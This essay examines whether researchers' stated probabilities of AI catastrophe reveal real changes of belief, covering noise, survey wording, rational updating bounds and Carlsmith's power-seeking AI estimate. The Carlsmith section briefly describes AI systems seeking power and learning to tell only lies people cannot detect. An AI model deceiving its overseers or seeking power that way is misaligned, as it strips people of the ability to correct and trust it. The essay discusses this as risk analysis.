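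Two statements of a person's odds can easily show a change in belief that never happened or hide one that did. Suppose each statement equals the person's real belief plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 units, the same as for Christiano's three answers. He chose those answers to illustrate a point, so 0.7 is a rough guess for him and may not fit anyone else. With errors of that size, the difference between two statements has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about 1. Even if the belief never changes, two statements will differ by 0.85 units or more about 39% of the time. If the belief falls from 34% to 18%, the second statement will still be no lower than the first about 20% of the time.

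A reader asked Christiano whether his daily answers were like samples from a distribution around one underlying belief, and suggested reporting the average. Averaging n statements from before a change and n from after it reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.7 × √(2/n). With six statements on each side, this is about 0.4, so the fall in the example would be about twice the typical error. A researcher would need about fifteen on each side to detect such a fall nine times out of ten, and even Christiano has published only a handful of comparable figures.

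Averaging reduces only errors that vary independently. If someone repeats the same remembered figure in five interviews in a month, the five count as one statement. An error that never changes doesn't affect a comparison, because it cancels when one figure is subtracted from the other. But an error that lasts for a whole period and then changes does distort the comparison, as might happen if a person spent two years among very pessimistic colleagues and then moved away. If each period has its own shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference can't fall below about 0.7, no matter how many statements the person makes.

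By the same arithmetic, errors large enough to explain why a person's number varies also make an exactly repeated number unlikely. With errors as large as Christiano's, someone whose belief stays at 30% would give an answer that rounds to 30% only about 27% of the time, and three fresh estimates in a row would all round to 30% about 2% of the time. A person who says 30% in every interview is probably anchored to that number.

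### When the question or the method changes

People can also change the question without noticing. Christiano at first compared his 50% chance of takeover if people made no effort to avoid it with his overall 22%. He then corrected himself, because the 50% covered only systems built by people and should be compared with his 15%. If people went on making no effort indefinitely, he thought the chance might be 80–90%, though he added that "no effort" might not be a fully coherent assumption. When someone asked whether his 7% for takeover by later systems covered only the first ten years, he said he hadn't drawn that distinction and his views weren't precise enough to draw it.

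The choice of event can affect a stated probability more than any plausible change of mind. In another forum discussion, a forecaster gave 20–30% for doom but less than 5% for literal extinction, which surprised a reader who had assumed the two meant the same thing. The difference between 25% and 5% is about 1.8 log-odds units, more than twice the fall in the takeoff example.

A change of method can have an equally large effect. In 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student interested in AI policy, estimated p(doom) by assigning probabilities to a list of claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom. One version of the resulting essay puts this first estimate at 30.6%, but Robins later gave it as 37.5%. He then multiplied it by three factors:

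- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had all failed.
- 0.2, because most superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, thought the risk was tiny.
- 0.6, because AI developers and governments weren't behaving as if they expected a disaster.

The three factors multiply to 0.09, which reduces 37.5% to 3.4% and 30.6% to 2.8%. A commenter pointed out that these factors largely determined the answer. Even if the first estimate had been 100%, the final estimate would have been 9%.

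In 2026 Robins went through the list again and got 42.2%. This time he dropped two of the factors, which he now considered mistakes, and replaced the third with a weighted average. He gave 60% of the weight to a superforecaster median of 0.88% and 40% to his own figure, which produced 17.4%. (The 0.88% was for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the event he was estimating.) His estimate from the list had risen by only 0.2 log-odds units, but his final estimate had risen by 1.8. Under the old method the new list would have given 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the change in method, as he said himself. Someone who saw only the two final figures would attribute the fivefold increase to the events of the year between them.

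Robins's number also moved between the two essays. According to the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins went from 3% to 8% during their July 2025 debate. The 2026 essay measures the change from 3.4%, so anyone comparing only the two essays would miss this step.

### Surveys whose median stayed at 5%

Random errors matter less in a large survey because they partly cancel out. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals several times since 2016, with almost identical questions. The table gives the median answers, as reported in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

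| What the question covered | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes the same | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |
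| Number of respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Conferences and journals they came from | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The newest published wave, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' overview, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, lists no extinction median for it.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both before and after the release of GPT-4, but this doesn't show that individual researchers kept the same opinion. Each survey wave drew a new set of respondents, and in 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from four more conferences and journals. If researchers from the original two venues had become more worried and those from the other four were less worried, the combined median could have stayed at 5%. People also prefer round numbers, so someone who moved from 4% to 6% might answer 5% both times.

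The wording of the question also affected the answers. Failing to control AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. But respondents who got the narrower question gave a median of 10%, and those who got the broader one gave 5%. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the result doesn't require any one respondent to have been inconsistent. The gap is 0.75 log-odds units, nearly as large as the fall in the takeoff example. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions that Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% with a similar question, about 0.95 units below the 5%.

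The most extreme wording effect comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. They gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it isn't clear which answers are more reliable. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who had thought less, though one would expect lower numbers if reflection brought them down that far.

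The stated odds also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of an event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question AI researchers had answered in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. The organizers thought the audience's interest in the topic probably explained part of the difference, though they had also changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced for over two years.

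Interest in the topic could distort the researcher surveys too, since only about 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano noted that 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad, but that the true share would be only about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. AI Impacts thinks a bias that large is unlikely, because the invitation didn't mention risk and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

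That last result is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5%. It also limits what we can learn from the figure about failure scenarios, because someone who has barely thought about the subject has no favored scenario to abandon. Only about a tenth of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so the median among machine-learning researchers could have stayed level despite large changes among the few hundred people who work on AI safety.

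### Whether such rough numbers are worth having

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these numbers. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents involving similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. The third is the forecaster's own judgment. In a 2022 tournament where participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from 0.25% to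 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

They argue that a good track record doesn't solve the problem. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing from their results which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare dangers for an entire career without anyone being able to tell. titotal also argues, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this figure would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

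These are mainly reasons to doubt that the numbers match the real risk. Detecting a change of mind depends instead on whether they match the speaker's belief. A person with no good grounds for saying 30% might still be reporting a steady belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people's estimates mostly reflect the opinions they held when they entered the field, because so little evidence bears on the question. They add that published medians may become anchors for later forecasts. If they are right, the numbers could be steady simply because nothing has prompted people to revise them.

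Researchers can also learn a great deal without changing their stated odds. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the hidden sides. Lohn suggests asking experts for three figures that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and their ignorance. An expert who answered 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would state a probability of 25%, and so would one who answered 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. A researcher could therefore go from knowing almost nothing to having strong evidence without changing the 25%.

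Others think rough numbers are still better than words. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in very different ways, and that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts when they call a risk negligible or say that restricting AI would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, calls this "a feature, not a bug", since changes show how people respond to events. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some newspapers wrote that it probably wouldn't, others that it might, and others that it would not. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% by February 11.

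That forecast combined the views of at least a hundred people, which would have averaged out much of their individual noise, and everyone could soon check whether the event had happened. An individual's p(doom) has neither advantage. Hickman's more general point still holds, because numbers let other people find mistakes. In one of her examples, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, would raise it to one in a thousand after a devastating AI-assisted cyberattack, and thinks such an attack has a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, since a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000. Nobody could find that error if the person had said only "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

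Christiano's own warnings show that even a rough number can be clearer than words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him in September 2026 as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which one reader could take to mean 2% and another 40%. Two months later, he said the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, which is still very rough but rules out most of those interpretations. Numbers don't remove all the ambiguity, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, which bewildered experts.

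Even with errors as large as Christiano's, some changes are too big to be noise. A rise from 5% to 50% is 2.9 log-odds units, about three times the standard deviation of the difference between two statements. Carlsmith's rise and Kokotajlo's fall were each less than one unit, so they could be noise if each man had just answered the same question on two different days. But both knew their earlier figures and were deliberately revising them, and Kokotajlo listed the events that had changed his mind. A researcher's report of having become less worried, with reasons, can be more reliable than either of the two percentages, just as people can often tell which of two rooms is warmer without being able to state the temperature of either.

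## How much a rational estimate should have moved

Even if every published estimate were exact, an unchanged one would be suspicious only if a rational person's estimate would have moved over the same years. People who argue that catastrophe could come by many routes think it should have moved little, while critics who suspect motivated reasoning think it should have fallen. Those who consider the published estimates too coarse to show a change need to know whether the expected change was larger than the measurement noise. Probability theory limits how a consistent person's estimate can change as evidence comes in, though it can't supply the right estimate for 2014 or today.

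### Why steady drift can be rational

A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Carlsmith illustrated this in 2023 with GPT-6, which didn't exist yet. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their probability of doom today should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

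Someone who breaks this rule will accept bets that they later regret. Carlsmith imagines a person who says now that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put doom at only 20%. This person agrees that, if such a model appears, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The model appears, the person takes fright and says 50%, and they must now sell for $30 a ticket that they value at $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the difficulty of collecting.)

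He thought he had made this mistake. His 2021 estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that people would build the relevant systems by 2070, so it implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest when facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. His later increase to more than 10% was therefore at least partly a correction of that error, and he wasn't sure he had received enough new evidence to justify it.

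The rule fixes only the average of a forecaster's possible future estimates, so one direction of movement can still be more likely than the other. Many people take the rule to mean that nobody should be able to predict which way their own estimate will move. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues against this reading in reply to Yudkowsky's remark that a better reasoner's beliefs would follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". In one of Lewis's examples, a forecaster gives the French president a 60% chance of re-election. The forecaster should expect the next piece of evidence to be favorable more often than not, since that is how a 60% favorite's campaign usually goes. Good news might raise the estimate to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average is still 60%.

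The essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose that catastrophe is certain unless someone solves alignment within 20 years, and that each year brings a 3% chance of a solution. The probability of catastrophe starts at 0.97²⁰, or 54%. After ten years without a solution, it is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The estimate rises each year that passes without a solution, balancing the small chance each year that a solution would have cut it to zero. The essay adds that a single large change is sometimes right, as when a person thinks only one obstacle stands in the way of dangerous AI and that obstacle disappears.

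Even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive and gives it a small chance of causing disaster is in a similar position as its arrival becomes more certain.

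A steady trend can still come from a mistake, such as counting the same evidence again each time someone else says it convinced them. One reply to the essay on updating points out that the remedy would then be to undo some of the earlier changes, and that extrapolating the trend would make the error worse. Lewis thinks it takes a record of many settled questions to tell whether a forecaster is too slow or too confident, but nobody has such a record for existential catastrophe.

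Under this rule, if a discovery would raise someone's estimate, then looking for it and not finding it must lower the estimate, at least slightly. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". That position is inconsistent, because someone who knows that empirical evidence can only raise their estimate should have raised it already.

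### How far an estimate can be expected to move

The same rule limits how likely a large change can be. Suppose someone at 10% gives a chance q that their estimate will ever reach 50%, and imagine that they stop revising it at the moment it does. With probability q they stop at 50% or more. Otherwise they end up somewhere else, which can't be below zero. The average of these outcomes has to be 10%, so

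0.5 × q ≤ 0.10, and therefore q ≤ 0.20

For a fall, the relevant boundary is 100%. Let r be the chance that the estimate ever drops to 5%. With probability r the person stops at 5% or less, and otherwise they end up no higher than 100%, so

0.05 × r + 1 × (1 − r) ≥ 0.10, and therefore r ≤ 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at p should give at most a p/b chance that their estimate will ever rise to a higher value b, and at most a (1 − p)/(1 − a) chance that it will ever fall to a lower value a.

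| Estimate now | Level it might reach later | Highest consistent chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 34% | 18% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 90% | 50% | 20% |

In Carlsmith's version, nobody should give more than a 1/x chance that their probability will grow by a factor of x. A commenter noticed that this limit doesn't apply to decreases. Someone at 10% could expect a 60% chance of falling to 5% and a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The weighted average is still 10%, yet the chance of halving is more than one half.

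A rational estimate of 10% can have up to about a 95% chance of falling to 5% at some point. That fall raises the probability of survival only from 90% to 95%, a factor of about 1.06, and the limit is 1 divided by that factor. A small probability has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise, so frequent small falls can balance a rare large rise. For someone near 90%, frequent small rises can balance a rare large fall.

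These limits also apply to the two clear revisions among named researchers. Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe at least doubled, and Kokotajlo's probability of survival doubled, so each should have put the chance of ever making such a change at 50% or less beforehand. Neither revision is surprising enough to suggest irrationality.

The limits matter most for extreme estimates. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million and later called even that too generous. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 0.01% chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. Someone at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. If either of them can easily imagine an announcement next year that would move their estimate that far, their present number is inconsistent.

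None of this is a reason to keep an old estimate. Carlsmith warns that the estimate may have been wrong, and that the person who made it may never have had a worked-out view of what they would believe later. He recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better estimate, even if they would once have called that change nearly impossible.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

These limits apply to a single change. For a whole series of estimates, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), compares movement with uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of the squared changes from each estimate to the next. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the estimate, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is how far uncertainty falls between the first estimate and the last. For a rational person, movement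 and uncertainty reduction are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate goes from p to p′, then

movement − uncertainty reduction = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The average of p′ must be p, so the average of the right-hand side is zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a series of any length.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), a working version of the same article, use two coin tosses as an example. Someone estimates the chance that both coins will land heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the drop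 in uncertainty, which starts at 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, and ends at zero after both tosses.

A researcher might give 30%, 45%, 35%, 50% and 30% in successive years. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.04, which total 0.095, but the researcher is as uncertain at the end as at the beginning. If many of their series on different questions looked like this, they would be changing their mind too much for what they were learning, but one such series is very weak evidence of that. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational estimate starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, and they think the true cutoff is about 1.31. A ten-point change adds only 0.01, so it would take more than 130 of them to pass even the lower cutoff.

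They then applied the test to real forecasts. In more than 7 million prices from nearly 300,000 sports events on Betfair, a British betting exchange, movement was 1.046 times uncertainty reduction. Excluding very small bets lowered the ratio to 1.012, close to the 1 that rational prices would give. By sport, the ratio ranged from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football.

Individual forecasters did worse. Among 3,408 volunteers who estimated the chances of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, movement was 20% higher than it should have been. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half.

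The Betfair prices moved too much early in a game and too little near the end, and these errors cancelled to give a near-perfect average. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer an explanation. In the simplest part of their experiment, 500 people started from even odds and received one clue, whose strength varied over 16 levels. They overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones. The switch came at about the strength that should move a person from 50% to 64%. By the formula the economists fitted to the answers, a clue that should move someone from 50% to 90% moves them only to about 83%. Early news in a game is usually weak and late news strong, which would produce the pattern in the prices.

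If AI researchers react in the same way, a single decisive finding would move their estimates too little, even if they had no wish to defend those estimates, while a stream of minor announcements would move them too much. The experiment used an abstract puzzle with small rewards, but the economists found the same pattern in betting and stock-option markets, where mistakes cost more.

### Why an unchanged number passes the test

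Someone who has consistently said 30% since 2014 has a movement of zero. Their uncertainty has stayed at 0.21, so the reduction in uncertainty is also zero. The series passes the test because the two are equal.

Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who misses or ignores a piece of evidence will also pass the test, because their beliefs match those of a rational person who never received it. The test checks only whether changes in belief are consistent with one another, so it can't detect missed evidence.

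An estimate that reaches certainty with very little movement can still be rational. In another of the economists' examples, a politician will win an election unless they commit a gaffe first. Suppose the chance of winning is 50% with 500 days to go. If no gaffe happens, an observer's estimate rises to 100% in tiny steps. Uncertainty falls by 0.25 while total movement is only about 0.0005, and a rational observer will see this happen half the time. Detecting too little movement therefore takes many questions. By the economists' most cautious method, 20 settled questions that all started at 50% would still be too few. With 200, the expected movement is 50, and a total below 14.6 would be suspicious. This method can't show that one researcher's p(doom) has moved too little, because it is an estimate on a single question that hasn't been settled.

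A critic who faults an unchanged estimate therefore has to show that the person learned something that bore on catastrophe. The same fact can bear on it much more for one person than for another, as in the earlier takeoff example. The first person put catastrophe at 50% after a fast takeoff and 10% after a gradual one, for an overall estimate of 34%. Learning for certain that takeoff would be fast would raise that estimate by 16 points, and learning that it would be gradual would lower it by 24. The second person's figures were 50% and 45%, so their overall estimate of 48% would rise by only two points or fall by three. Learning which kind of takeoff was coming would reduce the first person's uncertainty about catastrophe by 17% on average, and the second's by about a quarter of one percent.

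### How often the odds should change

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, used the same mathematics to argue that a thoughtful person's estimate should change often. Suppose someone's estimate starts at 50%, moves up or down one percentage point at a time, and stops at 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the total movement. The starting uncertainty is 0.25, so reaching certainty takes an average of 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week.

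Kwa expected fewer one-point steps in practice, because some news is much bigger than the rest and most people don't start at 50%. An estimate that starts at 20% or 80% takes 1,600 steps on average, and one that starts at 1% or 99% takes only 99. He still thought an ideal market's odds of AI catastrophe should move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

Several readers objected to the assumptions. One, Lawrence, described a person who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who would get no other evidence before it happened. In a typical week this person's estimate would fall by about a tenth of a point because a week had passed safely. The only change larger than a point would come from the catastrophe itself. Step size also matters a lot. If news came in ten-point steps instead of one-point steps, the average number of changes would be 25, a hundredth of Kwa's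 figure. Another reader thought that most of the uncertainty came from things nobody had thought of yet, which can't move an estimate until somebody thinks of them.

Kwa replied that the conclusion doesn't depend on such even steps. The stock market sometimes crashes suddenly, but a 1% move in a week is common. He also expected the evidence from a new model to arrive gradually, first from test results, then from public use, and then from months of research on whether people can supervise it.

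He and Lawrence eventually agreed on a joint statement that some reasonable models produce a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. They thought a capable reasoner would almost always get some evidence before the end. They noted that the best forecasters make many small changes, and that rounding these off makes their short-term forecasts worse. But they advised against trying to change an estimate every week, since people who fixate on individual news stories forecast badly.

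Kwa's calculation covers the whole path to certainty, and the years since 2014 are only part of that path. Over any period, a rational person's expected movement equals both the expected reduction in their uncertainty and the expected square of their overall change. The table applies this to someone who began at one in three, with an uncertainty of 0.222. Its figure for overall change is the square root of the expected squared change.

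| Share of the uncertainty that events were expected to remove | Expected movement | Same movement in one-point changes | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 22 | 5 points |
| 10% | 0.022 | 222 | 15 points |
| 25% | 0.056 | 556 | 24 points |
| 50% | 0.111 | 1,111 | 33 points |

If events were only slightly informative, a rational person could easily still be near one in three. If they settled half of the question, someone whose estimate hasn't moved would need to explain why. In the middle rows, the expected change is about as large as the difference between two statements of the same belief with noise like Christiano's.

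The overall change is an average, and actual changes can look quite different from it if they are skewed. If the evidence in the 10% row had a one-in-six chance of showing that there was no danger, the person would have moved only from 33% to 40% five times out of six. A small change would then be the most likely result, even though the expected movement is the same as for someone who typically moves by 15 points.

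The dispute about stable numbers therefore depends largely on how informative events since 2014 were, and about what. Researchers' own reports give only scattered hints. One person who replied to the essay on updating had expected powerful AI around 2050 and moved the date to between 2030 and 2035, mainly because of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which showed that larger models kept improving, and Minerva, a language model that could do mathematics. This person learned a great deal about when powerful AI might arrive but changed the probability of doom very little, lowering it slightly because other people had finally become alarmed.

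Carlsmith's experience supports the same conclusion. He expected language models to improve quickly, since researchers had measured the trend by 2020 at the latest. The newest models in 2023 still alarmed him, though he thought they shouldn't have changed his considered beliefs much.

### When good and bad news cancel

A researcher's estimate can also stay the same while they learn a lot. Suppose a researcher starts at 30% and receives four pieces of news over ten years. The updates are easiest to follow in odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the probability of seeing that evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if catastrophe isn't.

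| News | Effect on the odds | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 30% |
| A sudden jump in AI abilities looks less likely | × 0.5 | 18% |
| Progress is faster than expected, leaving less time to prepare | × 1.5 | 24% |
| Language models understand human values better than expected | × 0.8 | 20% |
| Companies race more recklessly than expected | × 1.67 | 30% |

The four factors multiply to 1, so the researcher's estimate ends where it began. Its movement along the way was about 0.03, which is more than the table for Kwa's calculation gives for events that remove a tenth of the uncertainty. Someone who saw only the first and last estimates would calculate zero movement and might accuse the researcher of ignoring the evidence.

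Such close cancellation is possible but not very likely. If four independent factors of about this size could each raise or lower the estimate, the researcher would end up within two points of 30% about 8% of the time. If they rounded to the nearest ten points, they would report 30% again about 19% of the time. One researcher could plausibly have this history by chance, but chance would be a poor explanation if most of a large group claimed it after each member had received different news.

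A researcher who says that the news canceled out should be able to list each item, which way it pushed their estimate and roughly how hard. They should also be able to describe the opposite news and say that it would have moved them the other way. Ideally they would also have written down a few numbers along the way, because people can easily decide afterwards how much each item counted so that the total comes out right. Kokotajlo gave most of such a list in 2023, for an estimate that did move.

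The forum post *my ai vibes are shifting* shows why the strength of each consideration matters. Its author had lowered their estimate from about 5% to about 1%, and listed eleven considerations in rough order of importance. Five pointed to less risk, including growing public dislike of AI and signs that revenue would be spread over many companies. Three pointed to more risk, such as rivalry between the United States and China, and three were unclear. A reader replied that it wasn't obvious why these considerations added up to a fall from 5% to 1%.

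The arithmetic supports the reader. The odds fell by a factor of about 5.2. If the eight items with a clear direction were equally strong, the three bad ones would cancel three of the good ones, and the remaining two would have to account for the whole fall. Each item would have to change the odds by a factor of about 2.3, which is a lot for a point about how companies share revenue. The author had written the post in half an hour and called the numbers "vibes", so this test may be too strict. But some of the items weren't new. People have wrongly predicted the end of humanity for centuries, and that was already a reason for doubt when the author's estimate was 5%. That record can help explain why an estimate is low, but it explains a fall only if the author had overlooked it before or had since given it more weight.

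## Whether the reasons people give carry their estimates

A researcher can list reasons for an estimate without showing that they produced it. Testing this requires changing a reason and seeing whether the estimate changes, which outsiders can do only if the researcher has published how the two are connected. Carlsmith published such a connection in 2021, when he multiplied six probabilities and explained each one.

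### What happens when one factor halves

Carlsmith first released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened. The last column shows how much each probability could grow before reaching 100%.

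| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | × 1.54 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | × 1.25 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | × 2.5 |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | × 1.54 |
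| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | × 2.5 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | × 1.05 |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Takeoff speed matters most at the fifth step, because Carlsmith thought that a trillion-dollar disaster might well stop short of a complete loss of power, especially if AI improved slowly. If someone who shares his figures comes to expect gradual progress and cuts the fifth probability from 40% to 20%, the total falls to 2.6%.

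To keep the total at 5.1%, this person has to double the product of the other factors. They can double the third factor from 40% to 80%, the only other one that can double, or raise several at once, for example by moving both the first and the fourth from 65% to 92%. Either change means believing something new about the world. Doubling the third factor means deciding that alignment will probably be hard, and the person should be able to say what they learned about alignment that led them to decide this.

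The order of the changes matters too. If an experiment led the person to raise the third factor a year before they stopped expecting a fast takeoff, the two changes are separate and the steady total is a coincidence, but their total should have been about 10% during that year. If they halved the fifth factor, saw 2.6% and then raised the third without any news about alignment, they were probably working backwards from their original total. When both changes appear in the same essay, a reader can ask whether the author would have raised the third factor even if the fifth had stayed at 40%.

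A complete offset is harder than this suggests, because gradual progress should also lower the fourth factor. Carlsmith gave that step a 35% chance of failing partly because he expected "warning shots", failures in weaker systems that people notice and correct. Slower progress leaves more time to act on them. If the fourth factor falls to 50% and the fifth to 20%, the total is 2.0%. Even if alignment were certain to be hard, the total would rise only to 4.9%.

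But halving the fifth factor may be too much. Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a fast takeoff, so his 40% already averages over fast and slow ones. He also gave reasons to doubt that warning shots would be enough. Developers might correct a system's behavior without correcting its goals, as when a penalty for lying teaches it to tell only lies that people won't detect. More capable systems would also misbehave less openly, which developers could mistake for success. He may have thought fast and slow takeoffs equally likely. In that case, if he gave the fifth step 60% in a fast takeoff and 20% in a slow one, learning that takeoff would be slow would halve the factor. If he gave it 45% and 35%, the total would fall only to 4.5%. He published only the average, so readers can't tell which is closer to his view.

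One of the report's reviewers, Aschenbrenner (2021), did use 20% for the fifth factor. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argued that other capable AI systems and rival states would keep a dangerous system in check, much as competition now restrains countries and companies. He also gave 25% for the first factor and 50% for the sixth, and his overall estimate was about 0.5%. He thought the danger depended on either coordinated deception by many systems over many years or "foom", an extremely rapid rise in one AI's abilities, and wrote that research into the likelihood of either could substantially change his estimate.

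Carlsmith replied that his argument does not depend on foom or on a single dominant AI. He pointed out that no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no power over it. He also argued that different developers' systems would probably fail together, because every developer would face the same unsolved alignment problem. The two men disagreed about how much takeoff speed should affect the fifth factor, and a reader can see how that disagreement changes the total.

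Aschenbrenner also described a harmless kind of offset. He counted mainly catastrophic losses of power at the fifth step, and said he would have given a lower figure at the sixth if he had included milder ones at the fifth. The broader definition would raise one factor and lower the other, which would explain an unchanged total without any new evidence.

### When the total shapes the factors

People also adjust the parts of a calculation to fit a total they find plausible. Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. He wrote that he had tried to keep his versions consistent with one another. He had also allowed for two general doubts when setting the individual probabilities, since detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

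Revising the factors when their product looks absurd is a sensible way to catch mistakes, since one of them may be wrong. But it means the factors partly reflect the product the person expected. Someone who changes one factor may readjust the others until the product looks right again, without noticing that they are preserving their original estimate.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% but gave no new factors, so readers cannot tell exactly which of his views changed. Even if he had become certain that people would be able to build such systems and would want to, the original calculation would give only 9.9%. He must have come to think that the systems themselves were more dangerous, or given more weight to routes outside the six steps.

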